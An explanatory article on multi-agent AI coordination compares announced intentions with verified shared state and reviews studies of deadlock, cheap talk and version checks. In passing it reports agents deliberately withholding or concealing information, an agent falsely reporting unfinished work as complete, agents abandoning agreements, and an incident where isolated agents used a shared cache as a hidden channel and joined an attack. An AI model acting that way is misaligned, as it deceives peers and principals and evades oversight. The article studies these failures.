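# Trusting announced intentions or checking shared state: how AI agents coordinate

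## Announcements, shared state and the meanings of silence

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that work in the same surroundings and each choose their own actions. Most agents that researchers study today run on a large language model, which by itself takes in text and returns text. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, describe how memory, planning and tools turn the model into an agent that uses them in a loop of observing, reasoning, acting and adjusting to the result. Such an agent can open a file, edit it, run the tests and try again.

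Developers combine agents because a single agent handles long and varied jobs poorly, and dividing the work into roles helps. But the agents then depend on each other. Qi and colleagues point out that one agent's invented fact or misdirected message can pass from agent to agent until nobody can find where the trouble began. The agents may also have different principals, the people or organisations they act for. For example, two programmers in one company can each send an agent into the same code without knowing of the other's request. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation and argues that it will become common as more programmers delegate their work.

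An agent that works beside others has to know what they are doing, and it can find out by being told or by looking. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that idles in a narrow car park and needs to tell other vehicles that it is waiting for someone ahead to pull out. The car behind could trust this message, or it could look up the lane to check whether anyone is pulling out.

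An announcement is a message in which an agent states what it intends to do, is doing or has done. An announcement about the sender's future actions is a declared intention. Shared state is the actual condition of the files, records or surroundings that several agents can read or change, as opposed to anyone's description of it. Mediratta and colleagues make the same distinction in their experiment, where one setting controls what an agent can see of the code and of its peer's work, and a separate setting controls what the agents can tell each other.

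The medium does not determine whether something is an announcement or shared state. In some of their runs, the agents exchanged messages by adding lines to a common file. A line there about a coming change is still an announcement, because it describes the code and is not part of it. Agents can also pass on information without announcing anything. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson (2026) gave four agents a small arithmetic task each and a shared data store that each agent's instructions presented as its own scratch space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one computation. Nobody had told them there was anyone to communicate with, but in some runs they solved the joint problem, always through the store.

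Verification means testing a claim against evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word, so asking an agent whether it is sure does not count. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists claims that need verification, such as "I fetched it", "I have no access" and "the document was not provided", and compares them with the actual contents of the agent's container, the sealed-off software environment in which it runs.

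### A renamed field

In a hypothetical example, agents A and B edit the same code repository for a program that runs a shop. A announces that it will change the billing file to handle a new tax. In the same file, it also renames the invoice field `customer_id` to `account_id` without announcing it. Meanwhile, B writes a monthly sales report in a different file, and the report looks up `customer_id`.

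What B believes, in the thin sense of the assumption its code rests on, depends on where it got its information and when.

| What B goes by | The field's name, as B has it | Result once the two changes meet |
|---|---|---|
| A's message alone | `customer_id` | The report fails |
| The repository, before A's change | `customer_id`, correct at that moment | The report fails |
| The repository, after A's change | `account_id` | The report works |

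The middle row is a stale read, meaning that the information was true when the agent read it but has since changed. If B looks too early, it ends up in the same position as if it had never looked, but with more reason to be confident. B has to look late enough or look again. Version checks automate this by refusing a write if the data behind it has changed. B also needs to be able to see A's work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on paired coding tasks, put each agent in its own container, so neither could see its partner's code while it worked. In that setup, "after A's change" means after the change reaches a place that B can read, which may be too late.

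A's announcement was true, and it might have helped, since a cautious B could take it as a reason to reread the billing file before finishing. But B could as easily take it as the full list of what A meant to do, and B couldn't tell from the message which reading was right.

Git, the usual program for combining parallel changes, does not catch the problem, because it reports a conflict when two people edit the same lines, and A and B edited different files. Towqir, He and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts*, describe the same pattern among human programmers. One branch renames a function, another adds a call to it under the old name, and Git merges the two without reporting a conflict, but the result does not compile. They tested their repair tool on 88 real conflicts, including renames, from 30 open-source projects.

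Xia, Wu and Park (2026) tested the pattern with language-model agents in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. A script changed a small function in Django, a widely used web framework, by renaming it, adding a required input or changing the type of its result. An agent that could not see the change then wrote code that used the function. In 105 of 108 runs, the combined code failed tests that each change passed alone. When the agent got a short message describing the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs recovered. In a simpler version of the task, agents that saw the changed code before they started had no failures from renames.

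Either a message or a look at the shared state can rescue B. The message in this experiment, though, came from a template that matched exactly what the script had done, so it was always correct and complete. The message in the running example is correct but leaves something out. The failure rate also doesn't measure how often this problem occurs in ordinary work. When Xia and colleagues ran agents on 417 pairs of real Django changes, they found it in one of 834 runs, probably because programmers had already made those changes compatible during development and review. Mediratta and colleagues, whose tasks were designed to require coordination like those in this experiment, found that in 53% of failures on tasks with a shared interface, the code merged cleanly and then broke over a name, a function's expected inputs or the shape of some data.

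### Four silences that look the same

Suppose B has read the announcement about the billing file and hears nothing more. Silence is the absence of a message that A could have sent, and at least four different sequences of events could have led to it.

A may be silent because it has nothing to report. If it added the tax without renaming any fields, B is right to keep using `customer_id`. The theory of distributed computing defines precisely when a recipient can infer something like this from silence. In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) consider a process that must send a message whenever some condition fails, over a link that delivers within a known time. If that time passes and no message has come, the recipient can infer that the condition holds. The inference depends on the sender's obligation. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) makes explicit that a process conveys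 nothing by staying silent if it would not have sent a message in any circumstances. No rule obliges A to report renamed fields, so B cannot infer from A's silence that no names have changed, even when that is true.

Silence from A may also mean that A has failed or that its message got lost. A might have crashed after the rename and before it wrote to B. Goren and Moses show that when a sender can crash, the receiver can infer from silence only that either the condition holds or something has broken. With language-model agents, a similar problem arises at the receiving end. In logs of paired agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, Mediratta and colleagues found that recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. An unread message is not strictly silence, since A did send it, but B still writes the same broken report.

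A may also have forgotten, or not seen that the fact mattered. To A, renaming a field is tidying up, and A does not know that anyone is writing a sales report. Khatua and colleagues describe two agents that agreed on which lines each would edit. They avoided overlapping edits but still failed, because they had never discussed what values their code should use. Both took that for granted, and nothing in the account suggests that either was hiding anything.

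Lastly, A may have withheld the fact, deliberately leaving it out to affect what B believes or does. For example, A's principal may want the change in by evening, and A may have thought while planning that mentioning the rename would start an argument.

Even a researcher with full logs has difficulty telling whether an agent withheld information or forgot to mention it. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports on a strategy game in which language models play against each other and exchange messages. The players announced about 41% of what they built overall but only 14% of their missile silos. The gap looks like concealment of what an opponent would most want to know, but the paper treats that interpretation with caution, partly because what a player mentions also depends on what stands out in a given turn.

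Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Hallucination to Scheming* that a firmer case would need evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to achieve it, and that it chose its output for that reason. None of this is visible in the output. They also note that omission gets little study because someone must specify what the system should have said before an omission can be scored. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission.

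The cause of the silence hardly matters for B's immediate purpose. If B reads the billing file after the rename, it finds `account_id` whether A crashed, forgot or deliberately withheld the news. If there was no rename, it finds `customer_id`. Checking the file therefore has an advantage over relying on messages, because B doesn't have to work out why A was silent, which it is in no position to do. The cause does matter when deciding how to respond. A lost message calls for an acknowledgement or a retry, and an oversight calls for a rule about what to report. Deliberate withholding is a reason to doubt A's other messages too, and more reminders will not fix it.

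### Omissions, false statements and broken promises

In the running example, A never says anything untrue. If A had written "no field names have changed", B could in principle have caught the false statement by comparing it with the file, but an omission gives B no statement to compare.

Researchers draw this boundary in different places, which affects what their figures mean. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) counts false assertions but excludes omissions and selective quotation of true facts, so A's silence about the rename would not count. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) sorts the public comments of agents in a market into truthful revelation, withholding and lying, and A's silence would presumably be withholding. *Trilemma* (2026) defines attempted deception by the effect on the listener, without reference to intent. An agent attempts to deceive if it systematically attempts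 to make another believe something false, even if it uses only true statements. For example, if B asks why A needs the billing file, A could truthfully cite the new tax and leave out its main reason, the rename. An agent can therefore have a low rate of lying under the narrow definition and still mislead often under the broad one.

A broken promise differs from both because the announcement and the action happen at different times. Suppose A announces "I will leave the field names alone" and later renames one. If A had already planned the rename, the announcement was false when sent. If A changed course halfway through, the announcement was honest but became wrong. B receives the same words either way. To separate the two cases, *When Agents Lie* (2026) has language models play repeated games in which they record a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. In the conditions with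 the most deception, over 90% of the departures from an announcement were already in the private plan. Outside an experiment, B has no access to such a plan.

The kinds can also occur together. In one run that Khatua and colleagues reproduce, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported the work complete with a tick mark, but the code was not there after the merge. The agent had both broken a promise and made a false report, and its partner had relied on the claim without any way to test it.

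### Three positions

Designers of such systems have taken three broad approaches to the problem. One is for agents to declare what they intend and keep each other informed, so that peers can build on what they hear. This idea has roots in the theory of joint intentions. Another is for each agent to check the shared state and act on what it reads there, whatever its peers announce. The coding agents in *CodeCRDT* (2025) coordinate this way, by observing a common document. The third is for agents to bind themselves by recording their declarations in a form that others can test or enforce. Leases, which are claims on a resource that lapse unless renewed, are one way to do this. *AECP* (2026) uses another, checking each agent's code against the commitments that agent recorded.

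On the declaring view, A should have mentioned renaming the field, while on the checking view, B should have reread the file before it finished. A designer who favours binding would say that A's announcement was too vague to be much use, and that A should have listed the fields it would change in a record that a tool could compare with the finished change.

Which of them is right depends largely on the facts. B may rely on hearing nothing only if the agents work under a rule that makes silence informative. If announcements are rarely incomplete or false, constant rereading wastes effort, but if they often are, trusting them leads to frequent mistakes. It also matters whether agents check when they can, and whether they take in what they hear. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% of them to an agent that carried on as if its partner's work did not exist,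 even though the partner had described it so clearly that a better announcement would not have helped.

The last point of dispute is whether shared state alone is enough. A file shows what a peer has done but may not show what it will do next or why. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that tracks versions of every file. It detects when two agents' edits to the same file conflict, but not when two agents write the same function with different inputs. The agents therefore add comments to the code stating who wrote each block and what it is for, which are in effect announcements stored in the shared state.

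## The case for coordinating by declared intentions

An agent's plan has no effect on shared state until the agent acts on it. If A has decided to rename `customer_id` but hasn't done it yet, B can't learn this from the billing file or any other code, however carefully it reads. B can only find out from an announcement.

Announcing a change early also avoids rework. If B hears about the rename before it starts, it writes `account_id` from the beginning, rather than discovering the change when it rereads the file at the end and having to fix the report. Correcting a field name takes only a few minutes, but other clashes are harder to undo. For example, two agents may each check an invoice, see that it is unpaid, and pay it. The shared state shows nothing wrong until both have acted, but a message sent beforehand could prevent the second payment.

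The claim is that if agents have suitable duties about what to announce, a peer can use both their messages and their silences to plan. This does not require agents to believe everything they hear.

### The duty to report a dropped goal

In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque examined what it takes for a group to act together, and worked out a duty to tell partners about a change of plan. Drivers on the same road follow the same rules and avoid each other without driving together. But if two friends are driving home in convoy and the one in front decides to stop for the night, the one behind would expect to be told.

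The theory of joint intentions starts with one agent and a goal, p. The agent has a persistent goal if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and will keep wanting it until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that the reason for wanting p no longer holds.

Giving each member of a group a persistent goal is not enough to make the group a team. Suppose agents A and B both want to issue monthly accounts that include a new tax, and A learns from its principal that the government has withdrawn the tax. A no longer has a reason to pursue the goal, so it can move on to something else without telling B, and B will keep doing work that is no longer needed.

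Cohen and Levesque therefore define a weaker kind of goal for team members. A member has p as a weak goal if it either is pursuing p in the ordinary way or has privately concluded that p is done, impossible or pointless and now has the goal of making that conclusion mutually believed. (A group mutually believes something if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.) The team is jointly committed to p when its members mutually believe that p is not yet true, mutually know that they all want p, and mutually know that each will keep p as a weak goal until they mutually believe that it is done, impossible or pointless. So A may stop working on the tax, but it must still tell B.

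Because of this duty, B can infer from A's silence that A has not given up on the accounts. If A had, it would have tried to tell B. Goren and Moses showed that such an inference needs an obligation to speak, which the joint commitment supplies. B still has to assume that A would notice the change and write in time, and that the message would get through.

The inference covers less than B might think, though. In the original example, the rename is a step toward the tax change, so A drops no goal and could fully meet the duty without mentioning the rename. B would then be right that A is still working on the tax but wrong to assume that `customer_id` is safe to use.

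Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus partly close this gap with their theory of SharedPlans, in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). They distinguish intending to do something oneself from intending that something be the case, such as that a partner succeed. In a full shared plan, the group mutually believes in a recipe for the whole task, some member or subgroup has a plan for each step, and the others intend that the step succeed. Most real plans are partial, and the group fills them in as it goes. If A intends that B's report succeed, A has a reason not to break it, and to warn B if the rename is unavoidable. But A has to know that B is writing a report, so B needs to announce its plans too.

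A team that reported everything would spend much of its time reading messages. Milind Tambe dealt with this in STEAM, a system that he described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) and used for teams of simulated helicopter pilots and football players. STEAM's agents first exchange messages to confirm that they are all committed to a joint step. If one of them later finds a reason to end the step, it weighs up whether to tell the others. In its simplest form, the rule is to send the message if

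τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the teammates do not already know, C_mt is the cost of the team falling out of step, and C_c is the cost of the message.

Suppose A applies this rule to the rename. It estimates that there is a 60% chance B does not know, that a broken report would waste 30 minutes, and that a message would take one minute. The expected loss from saying nothing is 18 minutes, so A should send the message. A's announcements are less useful the more B checks for itself. If B rereads the billing file before every run, the chance that it misses the rename might be 2%. The expected loss is then about half a minute, which is less than the message would take, so A should not send it.

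Sending fewer messages makes silence less informative. Under Cohen and Levesque's duty, B could infer from silence that A was still on course. Under Tambe's rule, A may also be silent because it thinks that B already knows, or that the news is not worth a message, and A can be wrong about either.

### When cheap talk is credible

These theories assume that team members want the same thing. Agents with different principals may want different things, in which case B needs another reason to believe A. Economists study such announcements as cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind no one and cannot be checked. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), describe two properties that make a statement about one's own future action more credible. The statement is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker's best choice is to carry it out. It is self-signalling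 if only a speaker who means it would want the listener to believe it.

A statement can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Robert Aumann pointed this out in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) using a stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if everyone joins in, and hunting a hare, which a player can catch alone. The table gives one player's points in Aumann's two-player game and in a four-player game that Madmoun and Lahlou set for language models in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025).

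| The player hunts | The others | Aumann's game | Four-player game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | All hunt stag | 9 | 10 |
| Stag | At least one hunts hare | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | All hunt stag | 8 | 3 |
| Hare | At least one hunts hare | 7 | 3 |

Suppose a player in Aumann's game thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability x. Hunting the stag earns 9x points on average, and hunting the hare earns 8x + 7(1 − x), or 7 + x. The stag is the better choice only if x is above 7/8, so the player has to be very sure that the other will hunt it too.

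The message "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing, because a speaker whose partner believes it gets 9 points for hunting the stag and only 8 for hunting the hare. But a speaker who plans to hunt the hare also wants to be believed, since that raises its score from 7 to 8. Players therefore have a reason to send the same message whatever they plan, so the listener should learn nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin accepted that this argument had force, but still expected talking to help stag hunters a good deal.

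In the four-player game, hunting the hare yields 3 whatever the others do. A player who plans to hunt the hare therefore gains nothing by talking the others into hunting the stag, so Aumann's objection barely applies. Hunting the stag also has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that all three others join in is above 3/10, which requires only about a 67% chance for each if they decide independently. The experiment therefore tested cheap talk in a game where, in theory, it had a good chance of working.

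Madmoun and Lahlou put four different models in each mixed group (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) and assigned them to seats at random. Each game lasted three rounds, and in some games each player broadcast one word of its choice before each hunt. The cooperation rate in the mixed groups was 0% without words and 96.7% with them. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The players quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the words in cooperative rounds. Some tried "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, apparently because those words did not name an action.

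This was a pilot, and Madmoun and Lahlou do not state how many games it contained. The instructions also differed by more than the chance to speak. Players with a channel read that their goal in that phase was to send a message that would help them coordinate. Silent players got no such hint, so part of the rise may be due to the wording. The size of the effect is also in doubt. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) published the study under the same title in conference proceedings, where the abstract gives the rise as 0% to 48.3%. The version with 96.7% does not explain the difference. Either figure would be a large effect from one word, but a team that coordinates half the time needs other safeguards.

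The same researchers also tested cheap talk in a game where a player can profit from a false promise. Each of four players received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplied and shared out equally. Players could then pay to punish each other. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token in the pot returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so a player did best by keeping its tokens while the others contributed. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, players got back every token they contributed, so they had little reason to break a promise. In that version, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480.0.

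Language models may also be slow to stop cooperating with a player who has misled them. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran 720 trials of a four-player stag hunt with six model families, including games with players that signalled cooperation and then defected. The other players detected the betrayal within one round, yet a substantial fraction kept cooperating.

More modestly, talk can make agents easier to predict. In *Communication Enhances LLMs’ Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), letting models communicate before play made their strategic behaviour more stable. That helps a peer that has to plan around them, although a predictable agent can still be uncooperative.

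### Honest announcements that become false

Agents that share a goal and never lie can still mislead each other. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents that meet at a crossroads. Each truthfully tells the other that it plans to wait. On hearing this, each changes its plan and goes, and they collide.

Politeness can have the same effect in a code repository. Suppose A announces that it will rename the `customer_id` field to `account_id`, while B announces that its report will use `customer_id`. A then leaves the field alone to suit B, while B switches to `account_id` to suit A. The report fails, as it would have if they had not communicated at all.

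In the notation of Liu and colleagues, o₁ and o₂ are what the two agents observe and π is the rule by which they choose an action. Their first intentions are ũ₁ = π(o₁) and ũ₂ = π(o₂). After exchanging these, they choose again, taking the other's intention into account:

u₁ = π(o₁, ũ₂) and u₂ = π(o₂, ũ₁)

u₁ may differ from ũ₁, and u₂ from ũ₂, so each agent has adapted to an action that the other may no longer take. Liu and colleagues call this "message deceiving", although neither agent intends to deceive. Another exchange may not help, because two agents with the same rule can both announce "go", both give way, and end up where they began.

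One method keeps announced intentions true by sharing them in one direction only. A leader chooses its action without hearing the follower's intention, announces it and sticks to it. The follower then chooses its own action based on its observation and the leader's announced action, u₂ = π(o₂, u₁). For larger groups, the method learns which agents depend most on which others and arranges them in trees. Each agent hears the decisions of those above it, makes its own and passes it down. In simple two-agent games, agents reliably found the best joint action with one-way sharing, but not with full sharing or no sharing.

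These agents learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards over many trials, so the results are a precedent rather than evidence about language models. The arrangement also has drawbacks. The leader decides without knowing what the follower planned to do, and the agents at the bottom of a tree have to wait for every agent above them.

### Messages and deadlock

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models can avoid blocking each other when they all act at once. It used the dining philosophers problem, a computer science problem from the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they reach a deadlock, in which each waits forever for a second fork. Each agent saw only its own state and whether the forks beside it were free.

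Without messages, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90.0% of runs, compared with 13.3% for players that chose at random. The models did worse than chance because they reasoned alike. In one transcript from a three-player game, every agent running on GPT-5.2 decided that a consistent order would help, and each took its right fork.

One round of messages hardly helped. Gemini's agents still deadlocked in 86.7% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, though that rise could be chance, with 30 runs per condition. In a February 2026 version of the study, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 25% to 65%. Each agent sent its message along with its action, so its neighbours read "I will grab my left fork" after it had moved. And only 29–44% of stated intentions matched the action the agent took.

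Several rounds of discussion before anyone acted worked much better. With three rounds, none of Gemini's 20 runs deadlocked, and with five rounds one did. Letting the agents remember the previous three or five steps made no detectable difference, with deadlock rates of 85.0% and 90.0%. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence for declared intentions, because remembering past steps did not replace discussing what each agent would do next. However, it covers one model and few runs, and the true deadlock rate after three rounds could be as high as 16%.

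A fixed rule prevented deadlock just as well without any messages. Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, and again none of 20 runs deadlocked. The agents ate more than they did after three rounds of discussion (0.733 meals per step against 0.557), and discussion took four to five times as many model calls. Taking turns, with each agent seeing the table as the last one left it, also ended deadlocks for Gemini, Llama and GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 agents waited too often and still deadlocked in 60% and 25% of runs, respectively.

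The agents needed some way to avoid all making the same choice. Discussion, a leader, a rule or an order of play can each provide one. If a designer knows in advance which resources the agents will compete for, a rule takes less work than discussion. The case for declaring intentions is stronger when nobody could have written the rule beforehand.

### Where agreed plans broke down

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied a task of that sort in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two agents buy from a common stock of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular combinations. Each agent can send up to five messages before both buy at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the stock of any resource, both get nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only scenarios that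 each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

Exchanging messages raised the pairs' joint reward from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible when their projects conflicted most, and from 56.8% to 87.2% when their projects were fully compatible. Agents with compatible projects also benefit because there may be several good ways to share the stock, and they have to settle on the same one.

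The pairs still fell well short of what either agent could work out alone. *When Plans Collide*, which describes a game of the same design, divides joint planning into learning what the partner needs, forming a shared plan and carrying it out, and reports breakdowns at every stage. Yao and colleagues found examples of such breakdowns. Agents volunteered information about their projects in only 55.7% of rounds. When an agent proposed a specific share for its partner, it usually did so in its first message, before either knew what the other needed. Some pairs split a resource equally because it looked fair, although their projects needed different amounts. After a poor result that had not exhausted the stock, pairs repeated the same purchases 29.2% of the time.

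Poor disclosure should be the easiest of these problems to fix, so Yao and colleagues gave one pairing of models full details of each other's projects at the start. Misunderstandings about the partner's needs fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, and the reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the best possible. But the agents abandoned agreements about as often as before, in 13.8% of rounds compared with 14.8%. A language model identified the misunderstandings and abandoned agreements from transcripts, and it agreed only moderately with human readers. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop in misunderstandings.

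Some agents stood by the agreement in conversation and then switched to a purchase that paid them more. Others seemed to lose track of it. They would propose a split, get their partner's consent, and then work out a new purchase from scratch in their private reasoning without mentioning the proposal. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and acknowledge that they have not fully separated such lapses from deliberate defection.

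Cohen and Levesque's duty requires an agent to tell its partner when it concludes that a goal is done, impossible or pointless. That would not have saved a plan that its own proposer had forgotten. An agent that has forgotten an agreement reaches no such conclusion, so it has nothing to report, and its partner assumes from its silence that the plan still stands.

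## The case for checking shared state

Agent A's rename can break agent B's report only if it is in the code, where B can read it. So even if A doesn't mention a change of this kind in a message, B can still find it by checking the file.

Checking also means less work for A, which doesn't have to know that B exists or remember to write to it. B can see the combined result of everyone's edits in one read. With ten peers, it would otherwise have to keep track of ten sets of messages, some of them out of date. What B reads can still become stale, because another agent can change the file at any moment afterward.

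### Coordination through traces

Programmers have built systems on this idea since the 1970s. In a blackboard system, several specialist programs share one data structure, and each adds to the structure when it finds something there it can use. In Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie Mellon University, one part posted guesses about syllables and others combined them into words and phrases. In the 1980s, David Gelernter's programming language Linda introduced the tuple space, a shared store where one program leaves a record and any other can pick it up by describing its contents. The program that left the record doesn't need to know which program will use it.

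In 1959, the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for a similar process in nature, the way termites build a nest. Each termite deposits material that attracts further deposits, so the nest grows without a plan or a leader. Ants similarly mark their routes with scent, which evaporates unless other ants renew it, so the colony gradually abandons routes that no longer lead to food.

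Rodriguez (2026) applied stigmergy to language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*. He argues that a shared piece of work can replace the mutual beliefs that Cohen and Levesque require, because every agent responds to the same object. In his experiment, agents had to fit 20 to 60 meetings into three or five rooms over five days. The timetable had 20 two-hour blocks, each with a penalty score for empty slots, double-booked people and uneven use of rooms. Agents saw one block at a time and proposed changes to it. The system tried each change on a copy of the timetable and kept it only if the penalty score fell. A block's record of past success faded over time, like an ant trail, so agents would return to it.

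Rodriguez ran 1,350 trials, 270 for each of five methods. Agents that coordinated through the shared timetable solved 48.5% of the problems within 50 rounds. Agents that discussed their changes solved 11.1%, and agents using a method he calls hierarchical control solved 1.5%.

The hierarchical method was a weak baseline. Its single agent always picked the block with the worst score and proposed one change to it. If the system rejected the change, that block was still the worst, so the agent picked it again. In 180 of the 270 runs, it never changed the timetable. Rodriguez replies that working on several blocks at once would require extra rules for dividing the work, and so be a different method. But the agent could move on to another block after a few failures without any such rules.

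The shared-timetable method also used much more computing, at about 617,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per trial, against 38,000 for the hierarchical method. Its thirtyfold advantage in solve rate therefore shrinks to a twofold advantage in tokens per solved problem, at 1.27 million against about 2.6 million.

More importantly, both methods read the same timetable and tested changes against the same score, so the gap between them can't be due to one using shared state and the other not. The discussion method, in which one model chose a block, a second proposed a change and a third approved or rejected it, comes closer to that comparison. But this group also worked on only one block per round, and it relied on a model's approval, whereas the shared-timetable method measured the result.

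It isn't clear that coordination mattered much. One agent working alone with the shared-timetable method solved 25 of 30 easy problems, as many as four agents did. The experiment is better evidence that small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) benefit from trying many changes and keeping those that measurably help. Also, a change to one block in the experiment never affected another block's score, whereas A's rename causes damage in a different file from the one A edits.

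### A store that agents did not know they shared

Abrahamsson's experiment with the hidden shared store is more convincing, because its controls remove the sharing. In one run with GPT-6 Astra, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another the digits of 659838. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither knew the other's number. Both first listed the store's contents, but it was empty because neither had written anything yet. Each then saved its own sum (34 and 39) under the name used in its task. When they listed the contents again, each saw a name it had not written, read the value and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

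Removing the shared store reduced joint success with GPT-5 nano from 15 of 49 runs to 0 of 49, but that control also removed the tools and the paragraph describing the store. A tighter control kept the tools and instructions but gave each agent a private store, and joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to 0 of 50. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without access to the original program, saw joint success fall from 47 of 50 runs to 0 of 50.

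Use of the store varied by model. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 read each other's entries in all 50 of their original runs, those on Claude Sonnet 5 in two of 50, and those on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. When another agent's entry was visible, at least one agent read it in 493 of 501 runs. Deleting the prompt's request to check the workspace again before submitting cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. With the second researcher's own wording of the tasks and prompts, GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded jointly in only 13 of 50 runs.

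These results limit the argument from A's rename. A rename has to appear in the billing file to take effect, but an agent can leave an intermediate result out of a store as easily as out of a message. The agents also didn't verify what they read. The agent that found 39 in the store couldn't check the sum because it didn't have the number, so it had to trust its partner.

Giving agents access to shared state can also have unwanted effects. Abrahamsson's motivation was an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during an evaluation used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Abrahamsson recommends keeping agents' state separate where possible and logging access to it.

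Even harmless agents can interfere with each other. The other two agents in the GPT-6 Astra run had unrelated sums to do, and both saved their results under the name `eighth_term`. The second write replaced 52 with 77. When the first agent read its entry back, it found 77, decided that this was wrong and submitted 52. If it had trusted the store, it would have submitted the other agent's answer.

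### Checking the version before writing

Databases can prevent such accidents with optimistic concurrency control, which H. T. Kung and John Robinson described in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981). It lets tasks run at the same time, on the assumption that most won't conflict, and checks for conflicts only when a task is ready to save. The main alternative is to lock the data, which makes other tasks wait. As *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the optimistic method, a task reads the live data and keeps its own changes in a private copy. When it finishes, the system checks whether anything it read has been changed, then either saves all of its changes or discards them and restarts the task.

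Version numbers are a simple way to do this check. In the running example, it would go as follows:

1. B reads the billing file, which is at version 7, and the unfinished report, which is at version 3.
2. B completes the report in a private copy, using `customer_id`.
3. Meanwhile, A saves the renamed field, and the billing file moves to version 8.
4. B asks to save the report and gives the versions it read, 7 and 3.
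5. The store finds that the billing file is now at version 8, so it refuses.
6. B rereads the billing file, switches to `account_id` and tries again with versions 8 and 3. The store accepts, and the report moves to version 4.

A and B never discussed the rename, but the broken report still didn't reach the repository. This works only if the store compares the versions and saves the file in one indivisible step. Otherwise, A could save its rename after the store compared B's versions but before it saved B's report.

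### Why the check has to cover everything an agent read

A simpler check covers only the item an agent is writing. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, notes that the web's standard protocol has supported this since 1999. The check stops two agents from overwriting each other's edits to the same file, but it would not have helped B. The report B was saving was still at version 3, so the store would have accepted the save.

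Database researchers call a related problem write skew. Suppose the billing file contains a function, `format_date`. A reads the repository, including the unfinished report, sees that nothing uses the function and deletes it. At the same time, B sees the function in the billing file and adds a call to it in the report. If each agent checks only whether the file it is writing has changed, both checks pass, and the report ends up calling a function that no longer exists.

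Both agents acted sensibly on what they had read, and either order would have been safe if they had worked one at a time. If A had gone first, B would have found no function and written its own. If B had gone first, A would have seen the call and kept the function.

Checking everything each agent read restores this safety. If A saves first, the billing file changes, and the store rejects B's report. If B saves first, the report changes, and the store rejects A's deletion.

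The difficulty is knowing what an agent has read. S-Bus, Khan's system, is a server that sits between language-model agents and their shared text, so it can keep the list itself. Whenever an agent fetches an item k, the server logs the item's name and its version v. When the agent asks to save an item w that was at version u, the server blocks all other saves and accepts only if

current(k) = v for every logged item k other than w, and current(w) = u

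where current(k) is the version of k at that moment. If the conditions hold, the server replaces the text of w, raises its version by one and lets other saves proceed. If they don't, it returns an error that distinguishes a change to w from a change to something else, and the agent can fetch the new text and try again.

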